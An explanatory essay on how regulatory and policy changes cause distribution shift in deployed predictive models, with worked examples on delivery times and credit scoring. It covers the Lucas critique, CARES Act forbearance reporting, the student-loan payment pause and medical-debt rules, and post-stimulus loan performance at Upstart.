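# Regulatory and Policy Changes as a Source of Distribution Shift for Deployed Models

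## Deployed models and the rules they assume

A predictive model is a program that takes facts about a case, called the inputs (x), and estimates an outcome that is not yet known (y). For example, a bank might use one to estimate the probability of default from a loan application. Developers fit the model to past cases with known outcomes, adjusting its internal numbers until its estimates come close to those outcomes. The model is deployed once an organisation relies on its estimates in daily work, and it then usually runs unchanged until someone refits it.

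A deployed model works only as long as new cases resemble the ones it was trained on. Saria and Subbaswamy (2019) observe in *Tutorial*, a short guide to reliable machine learning, that modellers typically assume their training data represent the place where the model will run, and that models built this way are not robust to shifts in practice or policy. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Stanford HAI's *What is Model Drift?* uses "model drift" for the resulting loss of accuracy, and lists user behaviour, market conditions and the seasons among its causes.

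Changes in rules can also cause distribution shift. Data comes from a time and place where particular laws, taxes, relief programmes and platform terms applied, and people behaved accordingly. A policy change is a change in any of these that people or firms have to respond to. It can change the data a model receives, or the outcome it predicts, from one day to the next while the model stays the same.

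### The policy regime as a label on the data

Statisticians describe data by a joint distribution p(x, y), which gives how often inputs x occur together with outcome y. We can add a label r for the policy regime, the rules in force when a batch of data was generated, and write p(x, y | r). Here r is a parameter, not a random variable. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) numbers the environments its data come from without assigning probabilities to the numbers, and *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* (2013) likewise treats its regime indicator as a parameter. In practice, a training set often comes from a single regime, so nobody can learn from that data how another regime would change the distribution.

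The distribution splits into two factors:

p(x, y | r) = p(x | r) · p(y | x, r)

Here p(x | r) is the distribution of cases under r, and p(y | x, r) is the distribution of outcomes for a case with inputs x under r. A fitted model estimates p(y | x, r) for the r in force when the developers collected their data.

The courier firm's model predicts delivery time from distance, hour of the day, weather and type of van. The city's speed limit is 35 mph, and for simplicity the vans always drive at the limit. A 7-mile delivery takes 7/35 of an hour, or 12 minutes, and the model, fitted to thousands of such trips, predicts 12. Then the city cuts the limit to 25 mph, and the same delivery takes 7/25 of an hour, or 16.8 minutes. None of the model's inputs has changed, so it still predicts 12. That is 4.8 minutes too short, and its predictions for all other trips on the city's streets are too short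 by the same proportion.

In this example p(x | r) has stayed the same and p(y | x, r) has changed, so the same inputs now lead to different outcomes. This is concept shift, and a dashboard that tracks only the inputs would not detect it. D2L's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes an extreme case in which the pictures stay the same but all the labels flip, so that cats become dogs and dogs become cats. Nobody could detect this from the inputs alone, and learning a reliable classifier is impossible without some assumption about how the old and new distributions relate.

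The speed limit was understandably left out of the inputs, because in one city's data it would have been 35 mph on every row, and a constant column cannot help a model explain differences in travel time. Had the firm pooled trips from towns with limits of 25, 30 and 45 mph, the model could have learned that travel time is distance divided by the limit. The cut would then have added rows with a limit of 25 without changing how limits relate to travel times. The type of a shift therefore depends partly on which inputs the developers chose. *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020) states that data from one regime inform a decision in another only if some conditional distribution is stable across both, an assumption that has to be justified.

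The pooled model would have faced covariate shift, in which the frequency of inputs changes but the same inputs still lead to the same outcomes. This shift is often harmless, but a model can do badly on cases that were rare or absent in its training data.

Under label shift, the overall frequency of the outcome changes, but cases with a given outcome look the same as before. D2L gives the example of diseases, which cause the same symptoms when they become more common. Suppose a city ends free flu vaccination and the share of clinic patients with flu rises from 5% to 10%. Both before and after the change, 80% of patients with flu and 10% of other patients have a fever. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a patient with a fever has flu rises from 30% to 47%.

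Measurement shift changes how the world is recorded in the data without changing the world itself. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes true values x from recorded values x* and describes this shift as a change in p(x* | x, r). A new coding rule can cause it. COVID-19 had no code of its own in ICD-10, the international classification of diagnoses, until April 2020, and Butler and colleagues note that earlier cases were recorded as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome.

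Measurement shift can also make a model look less accurate than it is. In the insurance data behind *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (2023), the formula for estimating kidney function changed between 2017 and 2018, and the results moved to a different heading. A prediction of poor kidney function then counted as wrong even when the patient's result was low, because the result was recorded under the new heading. Merging the six kidney headings into one fixed the problem. The study classifies this as label shift, but measurement shift describes it better because the change was in how kidney function was estimated and recorded.

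Leest and colleagues measured the effect of mistaking one type of shift for another, using a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music streaming service. Recorded activity can fall because people listen less, in which case more of them will leave, or because a faulty database join fills in zeros for people who are listening as much as ever. The team simulated both cases and estimated the model's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms. They did this by reweighting old cases to match the new inputs, a method that assumes covariate shift. The estimate was off by 0.01 when behaviour had changed and by 0.16 when the join had failed. In the failed-join case, assuming that the score had not changed would have given a smaller error of 0.09.

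Real shifts often mix the types. Butler and colleagues think most shifts in healthcare do. The speed limit could easily cause a mixed shift too, if customers on the far side of town got tired of waiting and ordered less.

### Two ways for a model to be wrong

Discrimination is how well a model ranks cases by risk, and calibration is how well its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. A rule change can make a model poorly calibrated without affecting its discrimination. In the flu example, a model fitted before the change gives feverish patients a 30% chance of flu and other patients about 1%, but after the change the true figures are 47% and about 2%. Feverish patients are still much more likely to have flu, so a doctor can still use the model to decide whom to see first. But a doctor who multiplies its probabilities by the number of patients to decide how many antivirals to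 order will order too few.

The courier's case is worse if some trips use the motorway, where the limit has not changed. Before the cut, a 7-mile street delivery took 12 minutes and a 14-mile motorway delivery at 60 mph took 14. The street delivery now takes 16.8 minutes, but the model still ranks it as the faster of the two. Multiplying every prediction by 1.4 (35/25) would correct the street predictions but raise the motorway prediction to 19.6 minutes, when that trip still takes 14. Recalibration, which adjusts a model's output level to recent outcomes without relearning the model, is enough only where the rule change affects all cases in roughly the same way.

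### Lucas's argument

Economists met this problem long before machine learning did. In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, attacked the way his colleagues used large statistical models of the economy to compare policies. Such a model has the form

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

where y is the state of the economy, x contains the policy variables such as tax rates, ε is random noise, and θ is a set of numbers estimated from past data. To evaluate a tax cut, economists entered the new tax rates as x and kept θ fixed.

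Lucas objected that θ summarises decisions. How much households spend out of their income, or firms invest at a given tax rate, depends on what they expect to happen next, and those expectations depend on the policy they think is in force. If λ stands for the policy rule, then θ is really θ(λ), and changing λ while holding θ fixed predicts how people would behave if they had not noticed the change. In Lucas's words, "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models".

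The paper's example of an investment tax credit shows how large the error can be. The economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effect of such credits assuming that firms expected them to be permanent. Lucas worked out what happens if the credit comes and goes. Firms hurry to buy machines while it is on, since the same machine will cost more next year, and wait while it is off. With a cost of capital of 14% a year and depreciation of 15%, a credit that firms expect to switch on and off almost every year changes their desired capital stock about seven times as much as a permanent one. For a credit that stays off for five years on average and then lasts one year, the factor is about 4.5. Lucas expected slower adjustment to reduce these figures somewhat. The tax rate in the data is the same in all these cases, but the effects differ because of how long firms expect the credit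 to last, which the data don't include.

Lucas's argument applies only when people's decisions depend on the policy and they learn that it has changed, so it covers only part of what can go wrong. A van on a 25 mph street is slower whatever its driver expects, and *The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation* (2019) argues more broadly that relationships can break down for reasons unrelated to expectations. The machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) adds that a more dynamic model does not avoid the problem, because the models Lucas criticised were already dynamic. Their problem was that a new policy could invalidate the evidence they were based on.

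Lucas thought his conclusion that policy changes alter the relationships a model estimates was of "only occasional significance" for short-term forecasting, which is most of what deployed models do. People mostly adapt slowly, and forecasters of the time were already correcting their equations by the average of recent errors, a form of recalibration. But Lucas gave an explicitly temporary income-tax surcharge as an exception. Households keep spending much as before out of a smaller take-home income, so forecasts that assume the usual relationship between income and spending are wrong immediately.

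Later economists looked for the effect in data and had trouble finding it. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, reviewed every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper, found virtually no evidence supporting the critique, and showed that the British demand for money had stayed stable. Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*, contrasts a 2005 study by Glenn Rudebusch, which judged the critique's importance modest for models of monetary policy, with a 2001 study by Jesper Lindé, which found that the usual test cannot detect the critique in small samples. The same survey describes one relationship that does seem to have changed with policy. The measurable link between inflation and economic slack flattened as central banks got better at keeping inflation steady. The small-sample problem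 probably matters less for a courier firm, which records more trips in a week than a macroeconomist has quarters of data.

The size of the change matters too. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) relies on an argument by Eric Leeper and Tao Zha that old relationships can still hold when an intervention is so modest that the public would take a long time to notice it. In *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, Xu (2026) trained several kinds of model, from linear regressions to transformers, on simulated economies under one policy rule and tested them under another. In the main experiments, error under the old rule was 0.08 or less, on a scale set by the normal spread of the data. Errors rose to about 3 to 7 when the new rule moved the economy into states absent from the training data, as more generous unemployment benefits and a higher carbon tax did, and cheaper entry for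 new firms pushed them as high as 19. Errors stayed between about 0.16 and 0.28 when the new rule only kept the economy closer to its usual path. These are toy economies, but the pattern fits the courier, whose model would hardly be affected by a cut to 34 mph.

None of this guarantees that a relationship will continue to hold. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) notes that invariance always holds with respect to a certain set of changes. A model that remained stable through the last three tax reforms may not be stable under the fourth.

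### What is different about a rule

*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) lists changes in technology, population and behaviour as causes of distribution shift, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) separates outside causes from shifts that a model's own deployment brings about. Policy changes are outside causes, but they are unusually easy to anticipate because, unlike most causes, they are written down. They also tend to have an announcement date and an effective date, whereas an ageing population has neither. The gap between the dates is useful to the deployer, but it can also cause problems because people may change their behaviour before the rule takes effect.

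A rule's effective date also shows where to split the data. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) uses an overnight policy change to illustrate sudden rather than gradual drift. The guidance for *dashi* (2026), a software library for describing dataset shift, warns that an abrupt change can divide a dataset into dissimilar parts. Training and validation data that mix these parts can then give misleading estimates of performance.

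Rules usually apply only within one jurisdiction. When a city changes its 35 mph speed limit, trips in the next town still run at 35 mph, and comparing the two towns helps separate the effect of the new limit from that of, for example, a wet month. Rules can also be reversed. If the city restores the old limit, trips recorded before the change become good training data again, so they are worth keeping.

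A rule applies to everyone at once, so the errors caused by changing it don't cancel out. Suppose the courier's ordinary errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 4 minutes. Over 1,000 deliveries they nearly cancel, and the average is off by about 8 seconds. After the cut, every 7-mile delivery is 4.8 minutes late, so the average over 1,000 of them is also 4.8 minutes late.

This often holds, but not always, because legislatures phase rules in, courts suspend them, and police enforce them loosely. If drivers slow only to 30 mph, the 7-mile trip takes 14 minutes instead of the 16.8 it would take at 25 mph. The text of a rule gives the date of the shift and usually its direction, but less information about its size.

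A rule change can affect a deployed model in several ways. It can change what a record contains, as when a relief programme alters what lenders report about a borrower. It can change the outcome that follows from the same circumstances, or close down an activity and end the usual pattern of demand. It can lead people to bring forward or delay purchases around a date, or criminals to move to whatever the new rule leaves unguarded. Private platforms can also make the rules, by deciding what users can post or what advertisers can measure. A language model trained on legal text may have to get the rule itself right.

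## Relief rules and the credit report

When an American borrower misses a loan payment, the lender usually reports it to the credit bureaus, private companies that keep a file on nearly everyone who has borrowed. The three large ones are Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. The file, or credit report, lists each account, what the borrower owes on it and whether payments have arrived on time. A credit score comes from a model that uses these entries to rank people by risk. Researchers at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, often use the Equifax Risk Score, which is designed to predict whether a borrower will fall 90 or more days behind on a payment within the next 24 months. Higher scores mean lower risk, and the researchers call scores under 620 subprime.

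A government can therefore protect borrowers by changing what lenders report, as the US Congress did in March 2020. The scoring models stayed the same, but one of their most important inputs no longer meant what it had in the training data.

### How a missed payment reaches the score

Payment history and card utilisation are among the biggest influences on a credit score. Payment history records whether each account is current (paid up to date) or past due. Utilisation is the total balance on a borrower's credit cards divided by the cards' combined limit, so someone who owes $3,000 against a $10,000 limit has a utilisation of 30%. Total debt, the length of the credit history, the types of credit and any new borrowing also matter.

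The companies keep their formulas secret, but a logistic model, a common design for credit scores, is enough to show the mechanism. It adds up a contribution from each input to get z, the log-odds of default, and converts z into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose z is −3.5 for a borrower with 30% utilisation and no missed payments. The probability of default is then 2.9%. A recent missed payment adds 2.0 to z, which raises it to −1.5 and the probability to 18.2%.

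Suppose the law requires the lender to report the account as current even though the borrower has skipped a payment. The model then adds nothing for the missed payment and estimates this borrower's risk at 2.9% instead of 18.2%, a difference of 15.3 percentage points. This is measurement shift, because the weight of 2.0 may still be about right but the model no longer receives the input it applies to.

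Utilisation is different because paying down a card balance reduces the borrower's actual debt for as long as the balance stays down. Suppose each 10 percentage points of utilisation above 30% adds 0.2 to z. A borrower at 80% with no missed payments has a z of −2.5 and a default probability of 7.6%. If this borrower uses a government cheque to pay the cards down to 30%, z falls to −3.5 and the default probability falls to 2.9%.

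The 18.2% risk estimate is also less certain under a relief programme. The model learned it from people who missed payments without permission, and some people who skip a payment with the government's permission could easily have paid. Their risk is probably lower than 18.2%, but the credit report doesn't show by how much.

### The reporting rule in the CARES Act

The Coronavirus Aid, Relief, and Economic Security (CARES) Act let homeowners with federally backed mortgages enter forbearance, an agreed pause in payments, for up to a year without penalty. It also automatically put student loans held by the Department of Education into interest-free forbearance. Lenders can ordinarily report a loan in forbearance as past due, but the Act required them to report such loans as current (Goodman, Li and colleagues, 2021, *Developments in the Credit Score Distribution over 2020*). The pause itself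 also affected how many people defaulted, while the reporting rule changed only what appeared on their credit reports.

The CARES Act did not require lenders to stop reporting a borrower as delinquent if the borrower was already behind, according to *How the CARES Act Protects Your Credit Reports and Credit Scores*, a guide from the credit-scoring company VantageScore. Many lenders stopped anyway. The New York Fed's *What Happens during Mortgage Forbearance?* (2021) found that about 8% of the mortgages that had entered forbearance by May 2020 were already delinquent, and that only about 30% of those kept the delinquent mark. Some of the others became current without any sign of a payment, depending on the practices of the servicer, the company that collects payments. Servicers still reported these loans as delinquent to mortgage investors, so the same loan could be current in one dataset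 and delinquent in another.

The Act also created no new code for loans in relief. Lenders were already setting aside large sums for losses while delinquencies barely rose, and Amy Crews Cutts called the forbearance data messy in Equifax's *May 2020 Market Pulse Series* (2020). Implementation also went wrong in places. WAMC, a public radio station in New York State, reported on a student-loan borrower more than six months ahead on payments whose scores fell about 20 points, apparently after the pause was applied to the account. Moneywise described a class action alleging that one company's mistake had put the credit of nearly 5 million student-loan borrowers at risk.

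The missing information was still available in the mortgage balance, which falls each month if the borrower pays and stays flat or grows otherwise. *Credit Scores Since the COVID-19 Outbreak* (Kowalik, Liu and Wang, 2021), a Boston Fed paper, used this to find households whose mortgage counted as current although its balance had not fallen for three months. In September 2020 they made up 5.2% of households with one mortgage, and about 10% of those in the lowest quarter of credit scores. Experian, which has an interest because it sells such data, reported that payment behaviour during relief was a strong signal of behaviour after relief ended.

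In the logistic example, if the same share, 5.2%, of borrowers marked current have a default risk of 18.2% and the rest have a risk of 2.9%, the average is 3.7%. A lender looking at its whole portfolio would see defaults about a quarter above the model's prediction, which it might attribute to the economy. For a borrower who has stopped paying, the model's estimate is less than a sixth of the true risk.

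### Why scores rose in a recession

The average household credit score had been flat at around 712 before the pandemic. Kowalik and colleagues found that it rose seven points between March and September 2020, although unemployment had reached 14.8% in April. After Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, the same relative improvement took three years.

Goodman and colleagues, at the Federal Reserve Board, studied an anonymised panel of Equifax credit reports and concluded that forbearance largely drove the increase in credit scores. Scores rose most among borrowers who had the lowest scores, and broke from their earlier trend just after March 2020. Among the lowest-scoring quarter of borrowers, delinquency fell most on mortgages and student loans, for which the CARES Act made forbearance mandatory. It fell less on car loans and credit cards, where relief was voluntary, and gradually rose again later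 in the year, when some lenders were probably ending their programmes. This difference between loan types is the analysis's best evidence that forbearance mattered, because better household finances alone wouldn't obviously reduce delinquency most on the loans that Congress had picked. But the analysis describes trends and has no comparison group.

The New York Fed's *What's Next for Forborne Borrowers?* (2021) compares two groups. Between March 2020 and spring 2021, scores rose by an average of 14 points among homeowners who took forbearance and by 7 among those who never did. Subprime mortgage borrowers gained 57 points on average. The 7-point difference between the groups does not isolate the effect of the reporting rule, because the groups differed in other ways. People who took forbearance tended to start with lower scores, which have more room to rise. They also cut their card balances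 by 23%, against 15% for the others, which would have raised their scores even without the rule. In most months, 30% to 40% of borrowers in forbearance kept paying, so the rule hid no missed payments for them.

The debts that mortgage forbearance didn't cover are a better sign that the scores had become misleading. Among homeowners who took forbearance, the delinquency rate on cards, car loans and other consumer debt rose by one percentage point in a year, to 5.8% in March 2021. Among other homeowners it stayed at about 2%. The average score of homeowners in forbearance was rising while more of them were falling behind on their other debts.

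Kowalik and colleagues disagree that forbearance was the main cause of the rise in credit scores. They regressed the change in each household's score on changes in its credit variables, one type of loan at a time. Credit-card variables explained 20% to 25% of the variation, while the variables for mortgages, car loans and consumer finance loans each explained 2% to 5%. A 10-point fall in utilisation was associated with a 9-point rise in the score. By their estimate, falling utilisation accounts for 30% to 45% of the increase in scores during the second quarter of 2020.

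They then estimated how much the reporting rule protected the credit scores of households that used it. In 2019, a household with no other delinquencies lost 13.7 points after missing mortgage payments for a quarter. In 2020, under forbearance, a similar household lost 0.9. For households that were already behind on other loans, the figures were 11.4 and 1.2. The rule therefore saved roughly 10 to 13 points for households that stopped paying, but these were less than 2% of all households. If each of them had lost 13 points, the average score would have risen by 4.14 points between March and June 2020 instead of 4.4.

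That calculation is sound for the households it covers. However, the paper leaves out student loans because the Act had suspended payments on all those held by the government. Its forbearance test also includes only households that were current and paying before the pandemic, so it misses everyone whose earlier delinquency disappeared from their record when they entered forbearance. Their records changed the most. The New York Fed's *Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments* (2025) followed borrowers who had been delinquent, but not in default, on a student loan in 2019. After the pause marked their loans as current, their median score rose from 501 to 575 in a year. The median for all student-loan borrowers rose by 11 points.

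The two sides are mostly describing different people. Lower card debt probably mattered more than the reporting rule for the average household, but the rule mattered a great deal for people who were already behind when the pandemic began. Card debt fell partly because lockdowns, which were part of the general shock, cut spending, and partly because stimulus payments and extra unemployment benefits, which were policy, put real money in people's accounts. Of these changes, only the reporting rule made the credit report less accurate.

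Lenders seem to have noticed the change at first and responded with caution. Goodman and colleagues found that the success rate of credit applications from low-scoring borrowers fell sharply early in the pandemic and stayed low, and that borrowing remained flat among the people whose scores had risen most. But the Boston Fed's *How the Student Loan Payment Pause Affected Borrowers' Credit Access* finds that student-loan holders appear to have gained access to credit after the pause cleared their delinquency marks.

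### Whether scores still ranked borrowers

A uniform rise in scores would damage calibration but not discrimination. The more serious worry was that scores had risen for the wrong people, which would make them worse at ranking people by risk. TransUnion wrote in a sponsored post in 2021 that its insurance risk scores, which use credit data to predict insurance losses, had remained stable and predictive. TransUnion sells these scores, and its evidence was that the median score had barely moved. A stable median doesn't show that the scores still predict losses, because the median would be the same even if every good driver swapped scores with a bad one, which would make the scores misleading.

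*The Role of Credit Scores in the Recent Rise in Credit Card Delinquency* (Sánchez and Mori, 2023), by economists at the St. Louis Fed, examines the people most likely to have misleading scores: those aged 20 to 64 whose score had been below 600 three years earlier and above 600 one year earlier. It compares their card delinquency rate with the overall rate in every quarter since 2003. The two rates followed similar patterns before the pandemic, but afterwards the gap between them widened and stayed wide, so a score that had recently passed 600 was a worse sign for lenders than it used to be. Sánchez and Mori call the evidence suggestive, and it can't separate the effect of the reporting rule from that of stimulus money or a temporary drop in spending.

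Scores from before the relief held up better. Jagtiani, Lemieux and Goldstein (2023), in *Did Fintech Loans Default More During the COVID-19 Pandemic?*, studied personal loans that the online lender LendingClub made between 2014 and 2019, more than a million of which were still outstanding when the pandemic arrived. LendingClub's own grades continued to rank borrowers by risk and identified the riskiest better than FICO scores, the most widely used credit scores. Among loans made in 2019, about 8.5% of those in the lowest FICO band defaulted, compared with about 14% of those in the lowest grades. But LendingClub assigned all these grades before March 2020, while credit reports still showed missed payments as missed, so the result doesn't cover scores computed during the relief.

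The relief rules also changed the recorded outcomes needed to test a credit score. *Cracking the tape* (2024), by the consulting firm Milliman, compares two scores on 4.07 million mortgages bought by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy home loans from lenders. It reports that both scores ranked borrowers well with or without the pandemic data. But the dataset counts forborne loans as delinquent, so default rates were much higher with the pandemic included. The pandemic data also widened the gap between the scores above 740, where the default rate under VantageScore 4.0 was about 41% higher than under the older FICO score in the full data and about 17% higher with the pandemic left out. Fannie Mae's 2020 records therefore overstate defaults for model testing, while credit-bureau records from that year understate them.

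*Normalizing Pandemic Data for Credit Scoring* (Breeden, 2025) compares scoring models trained on Fannie Mae mortgages with and without an adjustment for the age of each loan and the conditions in each calendar month. Breeden, who works at a credit-analytics firm, measured the models by their Gini coefficient, which is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. The adjustment made almost no difference in calm periods, but for 2020 and 2021 the unadjusted models scored 0.28 lower on average.

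This may not all be a loss of ranking power. The part of the adjustment that reflects calendar conditions moves every loan by the same amount in a given month, as Breeden points out, so it can't change the ranking within that month. Breeden attributes the gain to better training, but if the Gini pools loans from different months, some of the gain may come from knowing which months were bad. The tests also used the actual conditions in each month, which no lender knew in advance. Breeden's explanation, that forbearance kept observed defaults low, is hard to reconcile with what Milliman found in data from the same two companies.

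The problem remained in October 2026, when Tan (2026), in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, tested a model that weighs a borrower's history according to economic conditions. Tan trained it on mortgages from a boom and tested it on mortgages from a crisis. Using economic conditions raised AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter, by 0.015 to 0.021 on Fannie Mae loans. The gain was a quarter to a third as large on loans made in 2020 and 2021. Before fitting any models, Tan had warned that forbearance had distorted the default labels for those years. These data can't show whether the method works less well in a pandemic or the labels hide part of its benefit.

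### The return of student-loan delinquencies

Payments on federal student loans were paused for 43 months, until the end of September 2023. In late 2022, during the pause, a separate programme called Fresh Start marked defaulted student loans as current, and the median credit score of people who had been in default in 2019 rose from 564 to 608 within a year. For a year after the pause ended, a period officials called the on-ramp, missed payments were still not reported to the credit bureaus.

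By the end of the on-ramp, student loans on credit reports had a delinquency rate below 1%. In March 2025, the New York Fed combined credit reports with Education Department loan records and estimated the true rate at 15.6% of balances, or more than $250 billion owed by 9.7 million borrowers. That was worse than before the pandemic, but a lender that relied on credit reports could not see it.

The same analysis forecast what would happen when reporting resumed, using borrowers who had become delinquent between 2016 and 2019. The New York Fed's *Student Loan Delinquencies Are Back, and Credit Scores Take a Tumble* (2025) gives the result for the first quarter of 2025. The two sets of figures can go side by side:

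| Score before the delinquency appeared | Average fall, 2016–2019 | Average fall, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 620 | 87 | 74 |
| 620 to 719 | 143 to 165 | 140 |
| 720 and above | 165 to 171 | 177 |

The forecast of how far scores would fall was good, as one would expect if the score treated a reported delinquency much as it had before. The forecast of how many people would be affected was less accurate. The New York Fed had expected more than nine million borrowers to see substantial drops, but about 5.6 million had become newly delinquent by the end of March. Some borrowers may have caught up, and litigation had put others into forbearance. More than 2.2 million people lost over 100 points in a single quarter, including more than a million who lost at least 150. About 2.4 million of the newly delinquent had started the year with scores above 620, which would have qualified many of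 them for a new car loan, mortgage or credit card.

Most of these people had fallen behind before early 2025, since a payment counts as seriously late only after 90 days. What changed that quarter was that credit reports now included the missed payments. An alarm that compares each input's distribution with an earlier period, using a measure such as the population stability index, would go off at this point but would not distinguish new missed payments from old ones.

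A lender also had to decide how much weight to give the returning field. Training data from the pause contained almost no student-loan delinquencies. Data from before 2020 contained many, but they came from a different group of borrowers under different rules. The average delinquent borrower was now 40.4 years old, up from 38.6, and many had gone years without a bill. In May 2025 the government resumed collecting on defaulted loans, including by taking part of borrowers' wages, which leaves them less for other debts. The New York Fed thought it unclear whether the repayment trouble would spread to other kinds of credit.

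### Medical debts

The credit bureaus removed medical bills from many credit reports without a change in the law. When a patient doesn't pay a hospital bill, the hospital may pass it to a collection agency, which can report it to the bureaus. In 2022 Equifax, Experian and TransUnion agreed to delete paid medical collections and to wait a year instead of six months before listing unpaid ones. In April 2023 they also removed medical collections under $500.

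For a scoring model this is measurement shift again, since the same unpaid bill appears on one year's report and not on another's. The size of the error depends on how well the bill predicted default. If a medical collection adds only 0.2 to z in the logistic example, deleting it lowers the estimate from 3.6% to 2.9%, a much smaller error than forbearance causes.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that regulates consumer lending, argued that medical debts do little to predict whether someone will repay a loan. In January 2025 it issued a rule to remove them from credit reports. It estimated that the rule would take about $49 billion of debt off the reports of 15 million people and raise their scores by an average of 20 points. Trade groups for the credit bureaus and for credit unions sued. Under a new administration, the Bureau stopped defending the rule and joined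 the plaintiffs in asking the court to strike it down. In July 2025 a federal judge in Texas did so, holding that the rule exceeded the Bureau's powers under the Fair Credit Reporting Act.

The rule never took effect, so a lender that had already dropped medical debts from its model would have prepared for a change that didn't happen. The ruling did not reverse the credit bureaus' own deletions, which were a separate decision. Several states, including Colorado and New York, had passed their own bans on reporting medical debt. In October 2025 the CFPB issued an interpretation that federal law generally overrides such state laws. An interpretation doesn't bind the courts, so a lender working across state lines can't assume that a report without medical debt means the same thing everywhere.

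## Rules that change the outcome: loan defaults and pretrial release

A relief programme can change what borrowers do while the data stays accurate. Suppose the government sends an unemployed borrower enough money to keep up the payments on a car loan. The lender records the job loss and the payments correctly, but the default that often follows a job loss doesn't happen. In the earlier notation, p(y | x, r) has changed. Better records would fix a measurement shift like the one that forbearance reporting caused, but not this one.

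### Whether one adjustment is enough

As with the courier's vans, a single adjustment is enough only if the rule affects everyone alike. Under label shift, a change in the overall default rate from π to π′ moves every borrower's log-odds by the same amount:

z′ = z + ln(π′ / (1 − π′)) − ln(π / (1 − π))

If the default rate halves from 4% to 2%, everyone's z falls by 0.71. In the credit-score example, the default probability falls from 2.9% to 1.5% for the borrower with no missed payments and from 18.2% to 9.9% for the borrower with a recent missed payment. The model still ranks them correctly, and a lender can restore its calibration by subtracting 0.71 from every z until the relief ends.

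Relief seldom affects all borrowers equally. Suppose losing a job normally adds 1.5 to z but adds only 0.3 while generous benefits replace the lost wages. A borrower whose z starts at −3.5 and who loses a job then has a default risk of 11.9% in ordinary times and 3.9% under the benefits. A borrower who keeps a job but uses 80% of the available card limit has a risk of 7.6% throughout. A model trained while the benefits lasted ranks the employed borrower as riskier. That ranking is wrong once the benefits stop, and adding the same number to both scores cannot reverse it.

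A payment pause also shortens the time in which a default can happen. If 1% of the remaining borrowers default each month, 21.4% will have defaulted after 24 months. If no payments are due in six of those months, only 16.5% will have defaulted. A model trained on those loans learns the lower default rate as a characteristic of the borrowers, although the pause caused it.

### Defaults in 2020 and 2021

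In the recession that began in 2007, the share of American mortgages behind on payments rose from 2% to more than 8%. In 2020, it fell from 3% to 1.8% despite the surge in unemployment. These figures come from *On Target*, a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research.

Part of that fall came from how loans were recorded, since loans in forbearance usually counted as current. In *Why is the Default Rate So Low?*, Dettling and Lambie-Hanson (2021) instead counted borrowers as struggling if they were delinquent or in forbearance. They found that this combined share closely followed unemployment, over time and across states. People who lost income were still missing payments, mostly with permission. The measure overstates the trouble somewhat, because it includes borrowers in forbearance who kept paying.

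The support also kept some borrowers paying who would otherwise have stopped. An extra $600 a week until the end of July 2020 gave most unemployed workers more than their old wages, whereas benefits in a typical recession replace about 40% of wages. Dettling and Lambie-Hanson compared counties within states from March to September 2020. A one-standard-deviation increase in unemployment, about 4.5 percentage points, was associated with a 1.7-point rise in the share of mortgage borrowers who were delinquent or in forbearance. A one-standard-deviation increase in the generosity of income support was associated with a fall of about 2 points, roughly a quarter of the average share.

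These are correlations, and the support was most generous relative to income in poorer states, which differ in other ways. Rising house prices also helped, because owners in difficulty could sell at a profit. Still, the direction of the effect is hard to doubt. SIEPR estimates that about 2 million more mortgage borrowers would have been in default by October 2020 if those in forbearance had missed the same payments without it.

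A model trained on these loans would learn that job loss barely affects default. It would also treat some borrowers whose defaults were only postponed as borrowers who never defaulted. SIEPR expected borrowers who had skipped payments to owe an average of about $1,800 in postponed payments by early 2021, and more than $6,000 if they had a mortgage. A lender can leave the months affected by relief out of its next training set or keep them and label them, but it has to know which months they are.

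### Upstart after the stimulus

Upstart runs an online marketplace in which banks and credit unions make personal loans using its machine-learning model. Upstart (2020) told the federal consumer-finance regulator that the model sets each applicant's maximum loan amount and interest rate within the lender's policy. The rate has to cover expected losses, so the model needs good calibration as well as good ranking.

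The trouble appeared in loans made in 2021. Borrowers took these out while they still had stimulus money in their accounts, and had to repay most of them after the federal unemployment supplements ended that September. In March 2022 S&P Global (2022) reported that an analyst at Wedbush Securities had downgraded Upstart's shares because pools of its 2021 loans were deteriorating faster than pools from the previous three years. About two or more years later, the rating agency Morningstar DBRS found that losses on three of the 2021 pools were still above its initial forecasts.

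Upstart gave a more favourable account in an update on its credit performance, forecasting that every quarterly batch of loans its bank partners had kept since 2018 would meet or beat its target return. Of the batches bought by institutional investors, who generally took the loans to riskier borrowers, it expected 12 to overperform and five to underperform. If the figures are right, the errors were concentrated among borrowers whose ability to pay was most likely to depend on a government cheque. That fits an uneven concept shift better than a uniform one, although investors' returns also depend on the loans' price and interest rate.

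Investors in the pools' notes eventually got their money back. KBRA (2026), another rating agency, withdrew its last rating on one of the three deals in April 2026 because the deal had repaid all its notes, and did the same for a second in May. Repayment doesn't show that the forecasts were good, because such deals include a cushion that absorbs losses before the noteholders lose anything. Morningstar DBRS had already judged the remaining cushion sufficient.

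This evidence doesn't separate the effect of ending the relief from other causes. Prices rose fast in 2022 and squeezed the same households, and the forecasts came from the rating agency, not Upstart. The relief is probably why the 2020 loans looked so safe, but it is unknown how much it contributed to the problems with the 2021 loans.

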